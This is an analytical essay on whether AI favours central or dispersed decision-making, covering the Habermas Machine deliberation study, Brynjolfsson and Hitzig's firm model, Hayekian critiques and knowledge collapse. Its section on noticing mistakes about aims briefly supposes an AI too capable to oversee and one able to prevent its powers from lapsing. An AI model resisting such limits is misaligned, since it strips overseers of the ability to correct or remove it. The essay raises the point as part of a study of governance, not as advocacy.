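### Noticing mistakes about aims

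People usually notice a wrong forecast, for example when the hospital floods, but they may not notice a wrong aim. If an AI gave the easterners' minutes too little weight, the hospital would still open on time and meet every target, and the AI would correctly report that its plan had worked. Only the easterners could tell that something was wrong, and their complaints would matter only if somebody had the power to act on them.

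Existing institutions manage this partly through several checks. Rost gives the example of a central bank. Its reasoning may be obscure, but legislators can still question its governor, compare inflation with the target, and appoint a new governor. Rost argues that these checks would all weaken together under an AI that reasoned far beyond its overseers, and that the AI might be the only one able to judge whether the targets still measured what people cared about.

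This argument is strong for slow, complicated effects but weaker for simple ones, because voters can notice longer ambulance waits without following the reasoning. Rost also considers only a single AI, and acknowledges that several systems with different objectives might check one another.

Courts have already faced a mild version of the problem. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that estimates whether offenders will commit further crimes. Its maker kept its workings secret. The court let judges consult the score, with a warning about its limits, but did not let them base a sentence on it alone. That compromise works while judges can form their own opinions, but people may stop doing so if an adviser is nearly always right. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) warns that people would defer blindly to a supposedly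 superintelligent adviser because nobody would feel qualified to resist it.

Time limits require less work from overseers. The Romans could appoint a dictator in an emergency, but for no more than six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and then resigned. A city could likewise give an AI power that lapses unless the council renews it, but this works only if the AI cannot prevent the lapse. The comparison is also imperfect because Cincinnatus had fellow citizens who expected him to resign.

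### The Habermas Machine

AI can also help people agree without deciding for them. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people can reach agreement by discussing a question freely and rationally. More than 5,700 people in Britain, usually in groups of about five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

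1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts many statements that the group might endorse.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a simulated election picks the most promising.
4. The group ranks these, and everyone privately criticises the winner.
5. The system writes new versions in the light of the criticism, and the group ranks those too.

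In 75 groups, one member also wrote statements as a human mediator, after being trained and promised a bonus for winning. The others preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. But the mediators were not professionals, and outside judges saw no difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarized the group's opinions.

Groups also ended up less divided. The gap between the shares of members for and against a proposal grew by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, unanimity rose from 22.8% of discussions to 38.6%. Groups that only read one another's opinions did not converge. But groups seemed to converge just as much when the human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may have caused the convergence more than the AI did.

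Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and an analysis of the wording gave their views a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Opinions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

Tessler and colleagues then ran an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no experts and the system did not check facts, so it could have produced a well-written statement of a false belief that the group shared.

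Much of the later work questions whether agreement should be the goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted discussion to aim at consensus, and that a system built to maximise agreement may undermine what he valued. The objection is strong where a statement gets support by being vague. In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), Tessler and others partly answer it by suggesting that a useful statement might say where the group agrees and where it disagrees, to prepare for a vote. For the hospital, the council could agree on every travel time and vote only on the 2.25.

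*Habermolt* (2026) notes that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but the process is still limited because people have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes letting AI representatives do the discussing.

### Hall's "political superintelligence"

AI representatives are also part of a broader, three-layer plan by the political economist Andy Hall. In Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence* (2026), he proposed that AI should help citizens and governments understand politics and act on it, rather than settle it for them. He says that no amount of intelligence can undo conflicts of values.

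The information layer would make voters and officials better informed. Hall cites research showing that American voters knew more, and their legislators worked harder, where newspapers covered politics more. AI is not yet a reliable substitute for that coverage. His group found that in Japan, models recommended the Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because the models could read the party's website but few established newspapers.

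In the representation layer, everyone would have an AI delegate to follow council meetings, claim benefits and suggest how to vote. Hall's experiments show how such delegates can go wrong. Agents given repetitive, grinding work became more likely to voice Marxist grievances, and small changes in a proposal's wording could reverse an AI's advice to shareholders. The delegate would also belong to the company that made it, which could be a problem for a citizen who wanted to complain about that company.

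The governance layer consists of rules to stop AI companies from using their systems to dominate everyone else. Companies have published principles for their own models, but Hall objects that the companies can rewrite these whenever they like. He would rather negotiate binding rules at something like a constitutional convention. AI agents are not ready to write such rules. When Hall asked a group of agents to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 while they got almost nothing done.

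Hall discloses consulting income from Meta, among others, though his third layer would limit the power of companies like Meta. His first layer should help with disputes about facts. Delegates could also tell a planner far more than a ballot does about what people want. But if Adams, Brown and Clark each sent a faithful delegate, the delegates would vote in the same circle, and each would have the same reason to exaggerate how much its client cared.

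### Would people accept decisions by AI?

In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, far more people wanted help from AI than wanted to be ruled by it, and experiments suggest a similar preference. In 2020 Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people to judge different ways of making decisions for the European Union. Participants rated politicians working with an AI about as highly as politicians alone on the fairness of the process and the quality of the results, but tended to see decisions by an AI alone as illegitimate.

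AI can put people off even when its role is to help. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch gave 1,850 Germans descriptions of discussions run by AI or by people. Respondents were less willing to join the AI version and expected it to be worse. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) notes that this kind of study does not test what the AI produces. People who used the Habermas Machine knew that an algorithm had written the statements and still tended to prefer them. But they had volunteered for the study, and nothing they agreed on was binding.

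## Does AI make central decisions better than dispersed ones?

People may prefer not to let AI decide for them, but that preference won't necessarily stop AI from making the decisions. A café chain will let head office choose the menu instead of the local manager if that is more profitable, without asking its customers who should choose. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make the most careful argument that AI will make centralising more profitable. They accept Hayek's explanation of why planners failed, but treat it as describing two limits that AI can loosen.

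### Who should own the cafés?

Their model has a headquarters and two managers, who might run two cafés. Each of the three can put in effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what a café's neighbourhood likes to eat. Afterwards they bargain over the proceeds, and anyone who expects a small share puts in less effort. The economists ask whether the business produces more if headquarters owns the cafés or if the managers do.

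Suppose one more hour of a manager's effort adds value *v* when she works with headquarters on only her café. If headquarters directs both cafés together, so that they share suppliers and recipes, the same hour adds λ*v*, where λ measures the gain from coordination. If she runs the café without headquarters, the hour adds only α*v*, where α measures how much she can achieve alone.

The model divides the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that pays each person the average of what they would add if everyone joined the business in a random order. In half of the possible orders, the manager joins before headquarters and has to work alone. In a sixth of them she joins headquarters before the other manager arrives, and in a third she comes last. What she adds by coming last doesn't depend on who owns the cafés, so only the other cases matter:

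- If headquarters owns the cafés, she has nothing to run alone, and her extra hour earns her λ*v*/6.
- If she owns her café, the hour earns her *v*/6 + α*v*/2.

Central ownership therefore gives her more reason to make an effort if λ is greater than 1 + 3α. Headquarters also makes more effort when it owns the cafés, so central ownership produces more whenever this holds, which is the first proposition. If a manager can achieve 20% alone (α = 0.2), coordination has to add more than 60%.

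In the second proposition, as in Hayek's view of the world, a manager can't pass on her knowledge, and her café is worth nothing without it. Owning both cafés doesn't help headquarters when it bargains with one manager, because it can't run the other café without the other manager. The bargain no longer includes the gain from coordination, the managers lose the option of working alone, and the business produces less than it would if the managers owned the cafés.

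The first effect of AI in the model is to turn local knowledge into data that headquarters can also have. Software can digitise written records, learn unspoken skills from recordings of people at work, and find patterns that no human would notice, such as signs of fraud among millions of payments. Hayek's shipper knew about the half-empty steamer because he was there, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that Walmart's headquarters, with live data from every till, can now know more than a shopkeeper about stock and customers. Once headquarters can get this knowledge, the first proposition applies again.

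AI's other effect is to raise the amount that headquarters can process. By one estimate that they cite, conscious human reasoning handles as little as 60 bits a second, whereas some AI models in 2025 could take in a couple of thousand pages at once. For a chain with *N* cafés, of which headquarters can process *K*, the third proposition is that central ownership produces more if

$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \alpha\,\frac{N+1}{N-1}\right)$$

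With ten cafés and α at 0.2, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by about 6.2 if headquarters can process two cafés, 2.5 if it can process five, and 1.24 if it can process all ten.

Central ownership is better whenever this condition holds, but it can also be better when the condition fails. For example, a chain that can process five cafés and has a λ of 2 fails the test, but central ownership might still be better because the formula leaves out the extra effort that headquarters makes when it owns everything.

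The fall from 6.2 to 1.24 is also steeper than it would be in practice, because headquarters in this version owns either all ten cafés or none. A chain that can process only two cafés would leave eight without guidance if it owned all ten, but it could own just two. In slides for a September 2025 workshop talk, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe something closer to this, with knowledge moving to the centre gradually as *K* rises.

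The model assumes a gain from coordination, λ, without explaining where it comes from. It also leaves out the possibility of lying, because it assumes that once AI can record what a manager knows, headquarters has that knowledge. This is plausible for a café whose chain owns the tills, but much less so for a landowner who gains by hiding the lowest price she would accept. The model is therefore better evidence about large firms than about governments that plan for people with interests of their own.

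### Evidence from American shops

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that computers were moving decisions to the centre long before modern AI. In the 1980s, a system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. The company's co-founder, Debbi Fields, said the manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan."

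They also report that American business has become more concentrated:

- The four largest retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.
- Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017.
- Across the private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s.
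- The ten largest companies make up about 38% of the stock market's value, twice their share in 2010.

Firms that spend more on information technology also grow larger, mainly in sales rather than staff.

This evidence fits the model, but it also fits several other explanations. Concentration measures how much big firms sell, not who makes decisions inside them. A chain that let every manager write her own menu would raise concentration as much as Mrs. Fields did. When a national chain opens a shop in a new town, national concentration rises even though the town's shoppers have more choice. Nearly all the change also came before AI could do much of a manager's job, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that past trends need not continue as AI improves.

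Recent work on AI itself is more mixed. *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), an OECD paper, found that firms using older kinds of AI had not gained significantly more market power. For generative AI, which produces text and images, it found signs of openings for smaller firms and advantages for already capable ones. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) found that after ChatGPT appeared, areas with more exposure to AI gained about eight more new small firms per quarter than other areas, while fewer large firms entered. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, offers a way to reconcile these results with the older trend. In its model, large firms gain market share at first because only they can afford the fixed cost of adopting AI. As AI spreads, smaller firms adopt it and win back some of that share. This is a prediction, and nobody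 yet knows when smaller firms would start to regain share.

### What managers can do with AI

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's chapter, the economist Avi Goldfarb agrees that AI could centralise decisions but argues that it could equally decentralise them. Much of a franchise's unwritten knowledge, including how to handle marketing and supply chains, is at headquarters, while the local manager often follows a manual. If AI can extract unwritten knowledge, it can give headquarters' skills to a café owner. She could then forecast demand and manage stock as well as a large company, and might not need the franchise.

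In the model, this means that AI raises α. Suppose that headquarters can process all ten cafés and AI also lets each manager achieve 80% alone instead of 20%. The gain from coordination needed to guarantee that central ownership has an advantage rises from 1.24 to 1.98. If coordination multiplies the value of effort by 1.5, that advantage is guaranteed before the managers get AI but not afterwards. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention that headquarters' knowledge could move out to the cafés, but they expect the gains from coordination to outweigh this when the cafés depend heavily on one another.

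Goldfarb also questions whether coordination requires ownership. Online platforms such as Shopify give small sellers shared tools for payments, deliveries and analysis, while the sellers decide what to sell and at what price. To that extent, the cafés could have much of λ without changing owners. But the platform may gain power over its sellers. *The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts that AI agents will make it cheap for small specialist firms to work together, but that a few large companies may dominate the supply of AI models and computing those firms rely on.

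Coase explained the size of firms by comparing the cost of organising work inside with the cost of buying it outside, and AI should make both cheaper. *The Headless Firm* emphasises the falling cost of dealing with outsiders. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models the cost of organising inside and finds that firms want to be larger when AI gets better at coordinating, although their size remains limited. We can't tell from theory alone which cost will fall faster. A Harvard study found that start-ups built around AI are 25% smaller than their peers and have a lower share of managers (The Next Web, *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds*). But a new firm of ten people may still grow into one that sells to everyone.

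Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves list some forces that favour dispersed decisions. People may keep an advantage in rare situations with little data and in reading faces and voices. A rover on Mars must steer itself because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. Laws may require human decisions, and many people will want a human judge even if a machine is fairer. Local decisions may also work better in turbulent periods. They expect such cases to cover a shrinking part of the economy. When they presented the chapter, they replied "maybe" to the point that AI might empower the edges as much as the centre, and noted that single AI agents often beat teams of agents. But the earlier comparisons of such teams showed that the result depends on whether the work divides easily, and a team of agents on one task is a poor model of rival firms. They wrote in the draft that powerful AI "shifts"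 the best place for control, but their model supports only the claim in the published abstract, that it "can shift" it.

### Replies from Hayek's side

Economists who follow Hayek mostly accept that AI helps planners but deny that it gives them the knowledge they lack. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes information, the stock of what people already know, from knowledge, which people create by acting and dealing with one another. He argues that AI can collect information, but a planner that decides before anyone trades cannot have knowledge that only trade would produce. Like Mises, he thinks that planning inside a company depends on prices from outside markets. When he wrote, he could class all existing AI as narrow, but his argument would still apply to stronger AI if it replaced trade. AI agents can also take part in markets by bidding,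 selling and starting businesses, and his objection applies much less to them.

*The Algorithmic Calculation Problem* points out that models learn from records of what people did in markets, and that once a planner abolishes competitive bidding, the records no longer show what else people would have paid for. If a planner sends a lorry to one clinic, the data show where the lorry went, not how much another clinic would have given up to get it. Kantorovich's shadow prices measure this kind of cost, but only if the planner already knows what the lorry is worth to each clinic. The planner could hold an auction to find out, but would then be using a market to get the information the model lacked.

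Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, summarises the position as "prediction is not discovery". He thinks AI improves planning within firms and governments, as long as they operate in a competitive economy with real prices. This moderate conclusion is compatible with Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument about cafés.

Cosmos Institute gives the Sony Walkman as an example of discovery. Market research found that nobody wanted a tape player that couldn't record, and most of the company opposed the idea, but Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched it anyway in 1979. Cosmos Institute argues that no amount of data could have predicted its success, because people came to want it partly by seeing it. The example shows that surveys miss things, but Morita overruled his staff, so the decision to launch was itself central. Dispersal mattered because Sony was one company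 among many. If the Walkman had failed, Sony would have lost money and other firms would have carried on as before.

Cosmos Institute also calls dismantling the price system an irreversible wager. That is too strong, since eastern Europe rebuilt its markets after 1989, though with great hardship. The difficulty of rebuilding markets is still a good reason to try AI planning first in some places while markets continue to work elsewhere.

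### Thinking Machines' statement

In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company founded by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, published *The Future Worth Building Is Human*. It argues that central planning fails because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting" and belongs to the people who gained it through their work, not for lack of intelligence. A shopkeeper rearranging her display is pursuing several goals at once and learning from customers all day, so a copy of what she knows soon goes out of date.

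Thinking Machines contrasts this with chess and mathematics, where AI is solving long-standing problems on its own. In both fields, the goal is fixed and easy to state, and no relevant facts are hidden. Sending the nearest free ambulance to a patient comes close to meeting both conditions, because the dispatcher can see every vehicle and everybody wants a quick arrival. Deciding how many ambulances a city should pay for lacks a fixed, easily stated goal, and designing a service that patients have never tried depends on facts that are still hidden.

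The company has a commercial interest in its conclusion because it sells customers the means to adapt AI models to their own work. Ghaffary (2026), in *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*, reported that it launched its first model, Inkling, in the same month. Its evidence is also thin. It cites Toyota, which brought skilled craftsmen back onto its production lines in 2014 so that people would understand the work well enough to improve the machines. One company's choice does not show that a stream of live data would always fall behind the shopkeeper. It does suggest that a centre needs people who keep learning, and that the centre might undermine their learning.

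### Would people stop learning?

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, asked in the title of a 2023 article whether AI-enabled centralised control would work. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite the article as close in spirit to their own, and Zou also places Acemoglu among those who think AI may reduce the advantage of people on the spot. His later paper with Kong and Ozdaglar, *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), examines what could happen to knowledge if AI's advice is very good. It models people who need two kinds of knowledge. A doctor, for example, needs general knowledge of diseases and specific knowledge of her patient. Neither is much use without the other, and the effort she puts into a hard case produces both. The specific knowledge helps her patient, but her small addition to general medical knowledge helps mostly other people, so she has no selfish reason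 to make it.

AI that supplies the specific part gives her less reason to make the effort, and medicine stops receiving her contribution. If *X* measures how precisely a community knows general facts, it changes from one period to the next according to

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{X_t + c\,E_t} + \Sigma^2$$

where *E* is everyone's total effort, *c* is how much general knowledge a unit of effort yields, and Σ² is how much the world changes, for example when new diseases appear. Without effort, knowledge goes out of date.

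Knowledge can collapse if people cut their effort sharply enough when the reward falls. Economists call this sensitivity the elasticity of effort. If it is 2, a 10% fall in the reward reduces effort by 19%, and if it is 6, by 47%. When knowledge is already scarce, halving it cuts the effort needed to maintain it to about a quarter. The dividing line is an elasticity of 4, at which people's actual effort also falls to about a quarter. If the elasticity is 2, effort falls only to a half, which is more than enough, so knowledge recovers. If it is 6, effort falls to an eighth, which is too little, and knowledge dwindles to nothing.

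Above that line, a community with plenty of knowledge can still keep it, unless AI passes a critical level of accuracy, beyond which knowledge collapses whatever its starting level. Below an elasticity of 4, there is no sudden collapse, but more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge, and very accurate AI leaves people worse off. For large communities and an elasticity of 6, the best accuracy for AI is about 86% of the critical level. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes the policy that follows from the model, a temporary moratorium on AI agents while knowledge recovers and then a permanent cap on their accuracy.

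Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that the alarming result depends on an elasticity the model's creators never estimated. The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions in public. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, questions there fell by about a quarter compared with similar sites. But programmers may have moved the same reasoning to private chats, where researchers can't count it, and may spend the time they save on harder problems. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, adds that the model has no overlapping generations, so nobody in it can pass on what they know to the young.

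The basic model also assumes that AI adds no general knowledge, which is hard to defend now that AI solves long-standing mathematical problems. In an extension where AI does add some, Acemoglu and colleagues find that general knowledge can still fall far, but not to zero. A permanent cap on AI accuracy would be a drastic response to a danger that nobody has measured. Better sharing of what people learn always raises welfare in the model and has no comparable drawback.

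The model almost reverses Hayek's argument. He thought experts at the centre might hold the general knowledge but would lack the particulars of time and place. In the model, AI supplies the particulars and the general knowledge disappears. The danger would be the same if every doctor had a private AI adviser, so it doesn't come from centralisation as such, but centralisation could add to it. The manager at Mrs. Fields who only carried out the plan had little reason to learn which biscuits her customers liked, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralised control can weaken people's incentives to invest in their own skills.

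### A superhuman centre

A planner that reasoned better than any human would have advantages over dispersed decision-makers. If a cold snap raised demand for gas, a planner that could read every meter could redirect supplies within seconds, whereas people respond to a price only after it rises. It could remember every similar event, and its copies in different regions could share everything they saw. Unlike the Soviet factories, copies with the same objective would have no reason to request more than they needed. Modern solvers have also made the plan much easier to calculate.

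But the people a central planner governs would have AI too. Suppose the planner pays landlords to insulate their houses. The landlords' AI agents could find the cheapest material that meets the rules within minutes, whether or not it keeps the heat in. The planner could change the rules, and the agents would search again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call this a "red queen" scenario, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. AI makes planners better at planning, but it also makes the world harder to plan. A planner could stay ahead by keeping the best AI for itself, but that would give it an advantage over all citizens, not only dishonest landlords.

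The planner's aims might also be wrong, and achieving them would not reveal the mistake. Rivals can help because people can compare their results with the planner's.

Suppose ten regions must choose between two ways of teaching children to read, one of which is better everywhere. A region choosing for itself picks the better method 70% of the time. If both methods are in use, after a year people can tell which is better, and every region switches to it. The table shows how many years out of ten an average region would use the better method, for planners of different ability.

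| Arrangement | Planner right 90% of the time | Planner right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Planner chooses one method for all regions | 9.00 | 9.90 |
| Each region chooses, then copies what works | 9.70 | 9.70 |
| Planner chooses, but one region tries the other method | 9.82 | 9.89 |
| All regions choose for themselves but follow one AI adviser as good as the planner | 9.00 | 9.90 |

The less able regions beat the planner that is right 90% of the time, because they find out about their mistakes and the planner never does. A planner that keeps one region as a test does better still, so a central planner can get most of the benefit of rivals if it allows for being wrong. A planner that believes it is right 99% of the time has no reason to run the test, because at that accuracy the test would lower its score from 9.90 to 9.89. If it is really right only 90% of the time, each region loses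 an average of 0.82 years when the planner skips the test.

The regions that follow the same adviser do no better than the planner, even though each is free to choose. Letting people decide separately doesn't make their judgments independent if they all consult copies of one model, and even models from different companies share many of their errors. This is the best argument for the variety of AI systems that Thinking Machines wants, whatever the company's commercial motives.

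The example favors dispersed decisions in some respects, because anyone can see which method works, regions do not affect one another, and a bad year of reading lessons does limited damage. None of this would be true of an epidemic, where one region's mistake spreads to the rest and a year is too long to wait. The example also favors the planner, because everyone agrees on what counts as better. If the planner measured only reading speed, it would count a region whose children came to love books as a failure. An independent region could keep its method and let parents elsewhere judge it, but a region that the planner ran as a test would have to stop.

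### Power at the centre

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not claim that centralisation would be good for society, even where it is efficient. A dominant firm has more money for lobbying, and if it also runs the AI that people use to search for and summarise the news, it can influence what they know about its lobbying. Thinking Machines similarly argues that even a well-run centre that sets the values of everyone's AI "becomes a locus of power to be captured". The character of its present owners therefore offers limited protection.

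Thinking Machines adds that rulers have had to care about citizens partly because they needed their work and taxes. If machines did most of the work, that reason would weaken. Governments that live mainly on oil revenue are in a similar position, and most, such as the Gulf monarchies, are undemocratic. Norway has plenty of oil and remains a democracy, but it was one before it found the oil, and ordinary taxes still pay for most of its budget. Its example is most encouraging for countries that build strong institutions before they depend on a central AI.

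Goldfarb notes that dispersing AI could make cyberattacks, misinformation and advanced weapons easier to produce. A single authority could refuse to help with them, but some of ten thousand independent AI owners would probably help. That is a strong reason for central control of a few dangerous capabilities, such as the design of pathogens, but not for central control of ordinary decisions, such as how children learn to read.
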